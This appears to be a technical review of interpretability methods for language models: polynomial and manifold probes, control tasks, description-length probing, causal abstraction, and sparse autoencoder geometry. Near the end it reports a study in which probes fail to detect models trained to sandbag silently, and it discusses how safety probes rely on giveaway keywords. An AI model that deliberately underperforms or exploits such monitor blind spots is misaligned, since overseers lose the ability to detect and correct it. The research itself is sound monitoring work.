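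The same method has a more practical use in safety monitoring, where a model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Failure is an XOR because it occurs when exactly one of "the request is harmful" and "the model refused" is true. A linear rule combining a probe score for each statement had an AUROC of 0.906, while a rule using a single product of the two scores had 0.976. An analyst who knows that the target combines two readable features can therefore improve detection substantially by using one product.

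### Small neural networks

A network probe with one hidden layer computes K projections, sets the negative ones to zero and adds up the rest with learned weights. Its boundary is made of flat pieces, and with enough hidden units it can approximate almost any shape. This flexibility makes a success hard to interpret because, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) warns, the probe may compute a complex feature itself from simpler ones. This probably happened in the first Othello-GPT study.

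Quadratic probes can do this too, as in the agreement task, but we can read from their weights which directions they multiplied. A network's weights are much harder to interpret. It therefore makes sense to use a network first, to find out whether simpler probes are missing something, and then to look for the simplest family of probes that performs as well. This approach worked in the country puzzle.

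### Adding one degree at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a polynomial probe that can stop early. Their truncated polynomial classifier of degree N computes

score = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where z is the average activation over the prompt's tokens, k runs from 2 to N and r from 1 to R. Each term raises a projection to a power. A product of two different projections needs two such terms, because pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4.

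Oldfield and colleagues first train the linear part of their polynomial probe as an ordinary linear probe and freeze it. They then train the quadratic terms to improve on its score, freeze those, and continue to the next degree. The probe can stop after any stage and still be a usable classifier. When they trained all the degrees together instead, the shortened probes were unreliable.

The main test was WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many written to evade safety filters. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table gives test results as F1 scores, which balance missed harmful prompts against false alarms (100 is perfect). The neural networks had about as many parameters as the polynomials.

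| Model | Linear | Quadratic only | Neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beat the neural network on all four models and beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. These differences are small, given that an accuracy of 88% on 1,700 test examples has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gains were larger for particular kinds of harm, up to 10% over linear probes on some models.

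Changing the data affected scores far more than changing the probe family. Every probe in the table scored above 95 on validation prompts held out from the training set, but scored 9 to 13 points lower on the separate test set. For Qwen3-30B, the polynomial probe's lead over the linear probe shrank from 1.85 points on the validation prompts to 0.04 on the test set.

The "quadratic only" probe computes zᵀ(AᵀA)z, which is never negative, so its score cannot fall as an activation moves directly away from zero. The probe therefore could not give the negative weight that the country feature required, but it still did best on Llama-3.2-3B.

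The polynomial is attractive in practice because the classifier can save computation by stopping as soon as it is confident and computing higher degrees only for doubtful prompts. Oldfield and colleagues found that this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. One can also calculate how much each pair of neurons contributed to a decision. But when a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb scored 18.11, the top pairs contributed about 0.005 each, and Oldfield and colleagues concede that such explanations are hard for people to read. Adding a degree did not always help, and they did not test small datasets, where they expect more overfitting. Their experiments mostly concern harmful prompts, but other researchers have tested polynomial probes on lies.

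### Testing a list of shapes

All these probes grade a family by how well it predicts a label. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare shapes directly. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a feature's values are arranged. For each candidate shape, the analyst writes down how far apart any two values should be. To test whether dates form a circle, Tiblias and colleagues number the days of the year from 0 to 1 and set the distance between dates yᵢ and yⱼ to

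d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|

This is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. New Year's Day and early July are 2 apart, the full diameter, while 31 December and 1 January coincide. On a straight line, the distance is δ.

The method then looks for a linear projection W that reproduces these distances, by minimising

L = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

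over all pairs of activations xᵢ and xⱼ. Solving this exactly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues take a shortcut. They convert the target distances into coordinates with classical multidimensional scaling, a standard method for drawing a map from a table of distances. They then train a linear probe with three outputs to predict the coordinates. It is a subspace probe whose targets come from the hypothesis.

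They measure the fit on held-out examples by the stress:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A perfect fit has a stress of 0. The analyst repeats the fit for each shape on a list and picks the shape with the lowest stress. The list has seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a continuous circle, a discrete circle and separate clusters.

Tiblias and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on prompts in which three people do something at different times and the model has to say, for example, who was first.

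- **Dates** fitted a circle best. On Llama-3.1-8B the stress was 0.110 for the circle, 0.131 for a semicircle and 0.177 for a line. When the question was who did something in a given season, clusters fitted best instead.
- **Durations**, from a day to four years, fitted a logarithmic line, with a stress of 0.067 on the same model against 0.197 for an ordinary line. However, the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, and Tiblias and colleagues say that this may have produced the result.
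- **Times of day** formed a clear circle at the token where the time appeared, but the method found no organised shape at the last token of the prompt. These prompts also state the current time, and the two times may interfere with each other.

Tiblias and colleagues warn that rival shapes often have similar scores. Repeated cross-validation did not separate the top few shapes, so they resampled the data 500 times and tested the rankings statistically. This produced a winner for almost every task. But resampling the same prompts shows only that a ranking is stable, and with enough resamples even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. For the dates task on the base Llama-3.2-3B model, the winner changed from the discrete circle to the continuous one when they switched from cross-validation to resampling.

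Only a shape on the list can win, and the winner may fit badly. The circle came first for times of day on Llama-3.1-8B with a stress of 0.29. With few distinct labels, the comparison can become meaningless. When the question was who did something in a warm or a cold month, six of the seven shapes had exactly the same score, because any two points fit a line, a semicircle or a pair of clusters equally well. (The circle failed because its formula puts labels 0 and 1 in the same place.)

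Low stress also doesn't show that the activations themselves form the best-fitting shape. W can be any linear map, and a linear map can turn seven unrelated weekday directions into a perfect circle. Random labels gave high stress, so the method isn't just fitting noise. Tiblias and colleagues also found that adding noise within the fitted subspace made the model's answers worse, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the model uses the subspace, though it could do so without using the circle.

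### Learning the targets from data

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, removes the need for a list. An ordinary linear probe for release years has to predict the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe searches for whatever function f of the year a linear probe can predict best, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

Here zᵢ is the year and xᵢ the activation. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply, and f must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would always be the best solution. The probe then finds the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A final regression finds the direction in activation space for each function, and together these trace out the curve. On the ideal weekday circle, the method would find combinations of cosine and sine without assuming a circle.

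Modell applied it to Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Earlier work had found that the release date is linearly readable. The new probe found several other functions of the date that are also linearly readable, some more accurately than the date itself. Together, these functions approximately separate the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, the probe found functions that pick out many individual states. Moving activations along the fitted time curve also shifted the release years the model gave.

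The method still assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the date and added to it. But works from the same decade also share artists and styles, which may account for some of the separation between decades. The penalty on bending also favours gradual change, so a feature that alternated between odd and even years would be hard to find.

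## How a probe can report a concept the model does not use

Even a probe with the right shape for a concept can mislead if it has too much capacity or if something else in the training data varies with the label.

### Random labels in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 prompts "honest" or "deceptive" by flipping a coin, and trains a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for them. The labels mean nothing, but some linear probe will still classify all 1,000 prompts correctly. Write yᵢ = +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest, and require

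w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every prompt i

Fitting a linear probe to coin-flip labels on 1,000 activations means solving 1,000 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns, which are the 4,096 entries of the weight vector w and the bias b. If the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations have a solution whatever the coin flips were. A linear probe's boundary is a hyperplane, and in d dimensions a hyperplane can split up to d + 1 such points under any labelling.

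Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 for what happens with more points. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points in general position, the number that a hyperplane can produce is

2 Σₖ (N−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d

Cover and Efron give an equivalent count for systems of linear inequalities. For the four corners of a square, Cover's formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, and the two exceptions are XOR and its opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can produce exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the share is below one in 10⁷⁰, according to an approximation in the university notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Perfect training accuracy on 10,000 prompts would therefore be strong evidence that the activations carry information about the labels, but on 1,000 prompts it is no evidence.

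Testing on held-out prompts exposes the coin-flip probe, because its expected accuracy on them is 50%. It can still score higher by chance. With 200 held-out prompts, accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a researcher who tried all 32 layers and reported the best would get about 57% on average if the layers behaved independently. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report accuracy on another.

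Regularisation matters even when the labels are real. With 1,000 examples, infinitely many probes have perfect training accuracy, and they give different predictions on new prompts. Activations vary a lot along some axes and very little along others, and a probe that fits accidental differences often has to rely on the axes with little variation. If two prompts differ by only 0.01 along an axis, using that axis to move the score from −1 to +1 takes a weight of 200. The usual penalty on the length of w discourages such large weights.

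### Control tasks

Held-out data reveal memorisation only if they don't repeat what the probe memorised, and words repeat constantly in language. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

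For comparison they made up a control task. Every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "table" might count as an adverb throughout. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that has memorised them scores well on held-out data too. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

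selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

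The errors suggest that the larger network was also combining features itself. It often tagged the "Systems" in a company name like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger network separately detected that the word looked plural and that it looked like a name, then combined the two.

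Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. That layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe there can more easily identify the word and assign its usual tag.

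Researchers still use control tasks, and some have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched (copied into another run). Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

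### The case for the strongest possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that researchers should prefer simple probes. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a representation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss on new data estimates an upper bound on it. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher who deliberately uses a weak probe underestimates what the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues consider it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the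 probe has learned the task.

They also object to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, but memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity contradicted the study's other evidence. The probe that had looked most selective in an earlier comparison scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective. A representation that makes words easy to identify also helps with random tags, and the study attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation has no effect on how well a probe does on a random task.

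Pimentel and colleagues use information theory to prove that the activations of BERT, a Google language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, provided no two inputs produce the same activations. Under that condition, one can in principle recover the whole sentence from the activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

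One proposed remedy is to measure how much information an activation adds to a simpler baseline. In English, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty before probing. A probe on fastText vectors, which ignore context, reduced this to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. BERT beat fastText in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT cannot do worse, since its activations also identify the word, so its worse results in the other languages must come from limited training data.

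Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe cannot establish that information is absent. But their proof also makes the mere presence of information uninteresting, because activations that preserve the prompt preserve everything that follows from it. To explain a network, we need to know how easily later layers can get at the information. Limiting the probe is a crude way to measure this "ease of extraction", as Pimentel and colleagues call it. They concede that they have no definition of it and recommend that future work find one.

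### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because a label takes −log₂ p bits to send, where p is the probability the probe gives it. For a two-way label, a probe that is guessing needs 1 bit, and one that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 needs less than 0.02. But Bob needs the probe too, so the message also has to include the bits that describe it.

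The simpler of their two methods, online coding, never sends the probe itself. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

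where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly from few examples produces a short code. For the 1,000 coin-flip labels, each new probe would fit the past perfectly and predict the next block no better than chance. The message would average at least 1,000 bits, so the probe would save nothing.

Their other method, variational coding, sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for weights that need high precision. The two methods largely agreed. On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone suggested that the layer encoded the random tags better. The variational code needed 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. Without a probe, either set would take about 5.1 million bits. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random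 tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On a similar task, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a copy with random weights above the word vectors. The description length, measured with an online code, was 53% longer for the random copy.

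This seems the best of the three measures, since a powerful probe scores better only when its extra accuracy outweighs its added complexity. But the analyst still has to choose a probe family, because Alice and Bob must agree on one beforehand. If the label is a balanced XOR of two features, linear probes save no bits however many examples they are trained on, while a quadratic probe with one product term can save many. Low-degree polynomials are a reasonable compromise.

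### The non-linear representation dilemma

A short code still does not show that the network uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence, which ranks associations lowest, then interventions, then counterfactuals. Any probe result is an association on this ladder. Causal abstraction is the most systematic way to interpret interventions.

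Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to say what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They treat both as systems of variables that influence one another. The network implements the algorithm if some translation from network states to the algorithm's variables makes interventions match:

translate(result of intervening on the network) = result of the translated intervention on the algorithm

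For example, the task of indirect object identification includes completing the sentence "Ana and Ben found a map, and Ben gave it to" with "Ana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network has such a variable:

1. Run the network on a source sentence in which the first person gives, such as "Cleo and Dan found a key, and Cleo gave it to", and store an activation.
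2. Run it on the sentence about Ana and Ben, and stop at the same layer.
3. Rewrite both activations in new coordinates, using an invertible function φ called the alignment map. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable.
4. Copy those coordinates from the source into the second run, convert back with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.

The algorithm would answer "Ben" with its variable switched to "first", so the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Researchers usually train φ to maximize this accuracy, and they usually restrict φ to linear maps.

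Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that some alignment map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
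- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy in values from real inputs, as in the example. It holds roughly because the activations identify the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the network output it. The analyst then credits the network with a computation that φ performs. Tiago Pimentel, the lead author of the information-theoretic paper, also co-wrote this one, and both arguments depend on activations preserving their input.

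Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network for φ. On indirect object identification, the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in models with random weights, at every size tested. The theorem does not apply to these untrained models because they do not solve the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

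Flexible maps can also hide where a network computes something. In a small network trained to detect when two pairs of inputs are either both equal or both unequal, linear maps located the intermediate comparisons in the early layers and did much worse in the third layer. Non-linear maps matched almost perfectly in every layer.

Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in a curved form, but unrestricted maps can find variables that the network does not store.

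Sutter and colleagues themselves point out that the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Holding out random sentences would not have revealed this, because the same names would have appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which translations to allow. They relate the problem to an older one in philosophy, where permissive translations let almost any physical system count as running almost any program.

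Researchers can also compare maps of different complexity. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as its performance did, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests a linear representation but cannot formally justify the inference, and linear maps, too, were sometimes more accurate than the model itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes the related point that an observed effect may come from the intervention procedure itself. Researchers can check for this directly by repeating the analysis on a network with random weights.

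The dilemma is less serious for simple curved features, such as the country feature in BlueDot's puzzle. Moving an activation towards or away from a centre is such a simple intervention that the map can do little of the computation itself.

### Confounds in the data

A probe can be highly selective while reading the wrong property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". If every deceptive example in a dataset is longer than every honest one, a probe can score perfectly by reading length. It would fail if the examples were randomly relabelled, so its selectivity would be high. A more flexible probe trained on the same data could read length just as well.

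*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset of this kind. Researchers often test deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) with a separate benchmark for each. Sahoo and colleagues ran 250 questions from each of three such benchmarks through Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical.

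Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Regressing out the source subtracts each benchmark's average activation, which leaves all three classes with the same average. When classes are the same size and have the same average, the best logistic-regression probe gives every example the same score. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model had a perfect "deduction" direction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they did not try removing only option count and length. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options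 per question, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation.

The study's other tests are weak evidence against distinct modes of reasoning. The model's written reasoning resembled the intended type 42.5% of the time, slightly above chance. Steering between types corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for steering in random directions, but this test used at most 15 questions. The study does establish that the original 100% was uninformative. With one benchmark per type, no probe can separate reasoning from format. Separating them would require questions that share a format but need different reasoning.

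Safety probes can also rely on giveaway words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes for malicious intent across several language models. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. This shows that the probes depended heavily on those words, and the paper takes it as evidence that they were counting keywords. But an AUROC below 0.10 means the probes ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so the altered activations still distinguished the two groups, in the opposite direction. Perhaps malicious prompts look unusually innocent without their most predictive words. The study also ran a cleaner test, using harmless and malicious prompts built from the same vocabulary.

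*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* looked at sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets the text gives the behaviour away, for instance through a system prompt that tells the model to underperform, or written reasoning in which the model announces that it will. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Some information may survive such filtering, because attention carries it forward to later tokens. (Lie detectors face the same difficulty.)

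The study therefore also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. An AUROC of 0.51 is close to chance, so the probe is useless as a monitor for silent sandbagging. But this result doesn't establish what the probe detected in the unfiltered tests, because training may have changed how the models represent sandbagging, or taught them to give bad answers without representing the behaviour as sandbagging.

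## The shapes that sparse autoencoders assume

Bad labels cause many of the errors described so far, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid those errors by training without labels. An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units, each tied to a direction. Researchers work out what each unit responds to after training. They still assume a geometry, because an SAE's design determines which arrangements of activations a single unit can pick out.

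### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

An SAE usually has many more units than the activation has entries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained some with 32,768 units on Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-entry activations. In the sparsest of these, about 64 units were active at a time. The encoder gives each unit i a strength zᵢ, and the decoder adds up the units' directions in those proportions:

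zᵢ = g(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here h is the activation and ĥ is the rebuilt version. The SAE learns wᵢ, bᵢ, c and the directions dᵢ, which all have length 1. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

over a large number of activations. The first term is the error, and the second penalises total strength, which discourages the SAE from using many units at once. Without that penalty, an SAE with this many units could copy every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about its structure.

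Apart from the function g, each unit's encoder is a linear probe. There are three common choices of g. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and JumpReLU does the same to any score below a learned threshold. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

An SAE's decoder can only rebuild an activation as a sum of fixed directions, so it assumes the linear representation hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, there is a good set of directions for an SAE to find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers activations that are sums of a few directions from a well-behaved list, with every combination occurring. In that setting, any shorter list that still describes every activation perfectly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

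### What each encoder can isolate

Each unit is active in some region of activation space. It can stand for a single concept only if that region contains the concept's activations and no others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this a duality, because every encoder implies a matching assumption about how concepts are laid out.

A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a linear probe could separate that concept from everything else. In the earlier example of a food direction, the country texts lay between two groups of other texts, so no ReLU unit can be active for all the country texts and none of the others.

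In a TopK autoencoder, whether a unit is active depends on the other units' scores. If k is 1 and there are no biases, a unit is active wherever its score is the highest, which is a pyramid-shaped region with its tip at the origin. Doubling the activation doubles every score and leaves the same unit highest, so this encoder can separate concepts by angle but not by length. TopK also uses the same number of units for every activation, however simple or complex.

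Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units had an F1 score of 1 for a separable cluster but at most 0.5 for an inseparable one. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK reduced the error on a cluster below 20% of its variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders used more units for the more complex clusters.

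They then designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle both cases. It gives each unit a point in activation space instead of a direction and measures the squared distance from the activation to each point. It then converts the distances into strengths that add up to 1, and distant points get a strength of 0. At one setting, squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 give strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. SpaDE's best units scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They also scored 1 on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on several classes of photograph, including French horns and petrol pumps, in the image model DINOv2.

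In all these tests the concepts were mutually exclusive, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, and this favours SpaDE. An activation in a language model usually combines several concepts, such as a weekday and a temperature. A SpaDE point near such activations has to represent a combination, such as "cold Monday". Bhalla and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, none of these points can lie close to the curve for either concept alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variation in activations, while every standard SAE they trained explained at least 84%.

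### One curve, many units

Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the weekday circle. Two directions at right angles span its plane, but a unit's strength cannot be negative, so two units along those directions reach only a quarter of the circle. Four units, one pointing each way along each axis, rebuild the circle perfectly.

Adding more units can still reduce the penalty. Halfway between two of the four directions, both units need a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, whereas a single unit pointing at that spot would need only 1. With 8 evenly spaced units the worst total falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. As they added units, the units divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of units.

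Michaud and colleagues worry that common curves could use up units that would otherwise represent rarer features. In their simulation of an SAE with 100 million units, one very common curved feature took most of the units, so the SAE learned only 3 million features. But when they trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the units did not divide up the shape. They don't know which case is closer to real language models.

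Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold:

- **Compact capture:** a small, fixed group of units rebuilds every point, with strengths that vary smoothly along the manifold.
- **Shattering:** each unit covers its own stretch, and different stretches share almost no units.
- **Dilution:** the units overlap, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

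They first trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Raising k moved the SAEs from shattering to compact capture and then to dilution. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Priors in Time*. If an SAE reconstructs a surface accurately with no more active units than the surface has dimensions, some neighbouring points must activate different sets of units.

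Bhalla and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that varied one quantity, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". For each manifold, they picked SAE units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variation, and measured how accurately the chosen units rebuilt the manifold. If the SAE had captured the manifold compactly, accuracy would have stopped improving once the number of units reached the manifold's dimension. Averaged over five types of SAE, accuracy kept improving well beyond that point, which indicates dilution. When the prompts varied the year, most SAEs had some units that responded to its last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

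One curved feature can therefore look like many separate ones. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve with a unit labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and a unit labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but an analyst reading a list of units would find two weather topics and could easily miss that the model has a temperature scale. Steering with one of these units can also push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

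How an SAE divides a curve seems to depend more on the SAE than on the language model. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the same layer, the SAEs' directions matched poorly, but their outputs along a given manifold agreed closely. Researchers can partly reassemble a curve by clustering units that tend to be active together.

Another approach builds the groups in from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which give each concept a block of several directions and, in one version, keep only the k blocks with the largest total strength. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that a whole colour circle can then switch on as one item. On the image model DINOv3, blocks described activations more efficiently than ordinary SAEs did. Applying them to InceptionV1, an older image model, showed that a well-known set of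 curve-detecting neurons all read from one manifold. The analyst still has to choose the block size, and the published tests are on image models.

### Stored linearly but not linearly readable

Superposition can make a linear probe or an SAE fail even if every concept is a straight direction. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when concepts occur in new combinations. Its simplest case, which can be worked out by hand, has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two active at once.

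Let the concepts have strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, and directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The activation is

h = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃)

An analyst wants to detect whether z₁ is above 0.5, but in the training data concepts 1 and 3 each occur only with concept 2. The first coordinate equals z₁ when concept 1 is present, and is zero or negative when concept 3 is present instead. A probe that tests whether the first coordinate is above 0.5 is therefore perfect on the training data and on any held-out data with the same pairings.

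Now suppose concepts 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, with strengths 0.9 and 0.6. The activation is (0.3, −0.6), and the probe gives a false negative. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three-quarters of the cases in which z₁ is above 0.5. Even with this pairing in the training data, no linear probe would be perfect, because the true boundary bends. The points (0.6, 1) and (−0.4, −1) both have z₁ = 0.6, but their midpoint, (0.1, 0), has z₁ = 0.1.

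The concept strengths can still be recovered from (0.3, −0.6). Concepts 1 and 2 would require z₂ = −0.6, and concepts 2 and 3 would require z₃ = −0.3. Strengths cannot be negative, so the active pair must be 1 and 3, which gives z₃ = 0.6 and z₁ = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. This method is non-linear because it first identifies which concepts are active and then applies a different formula for each pair.

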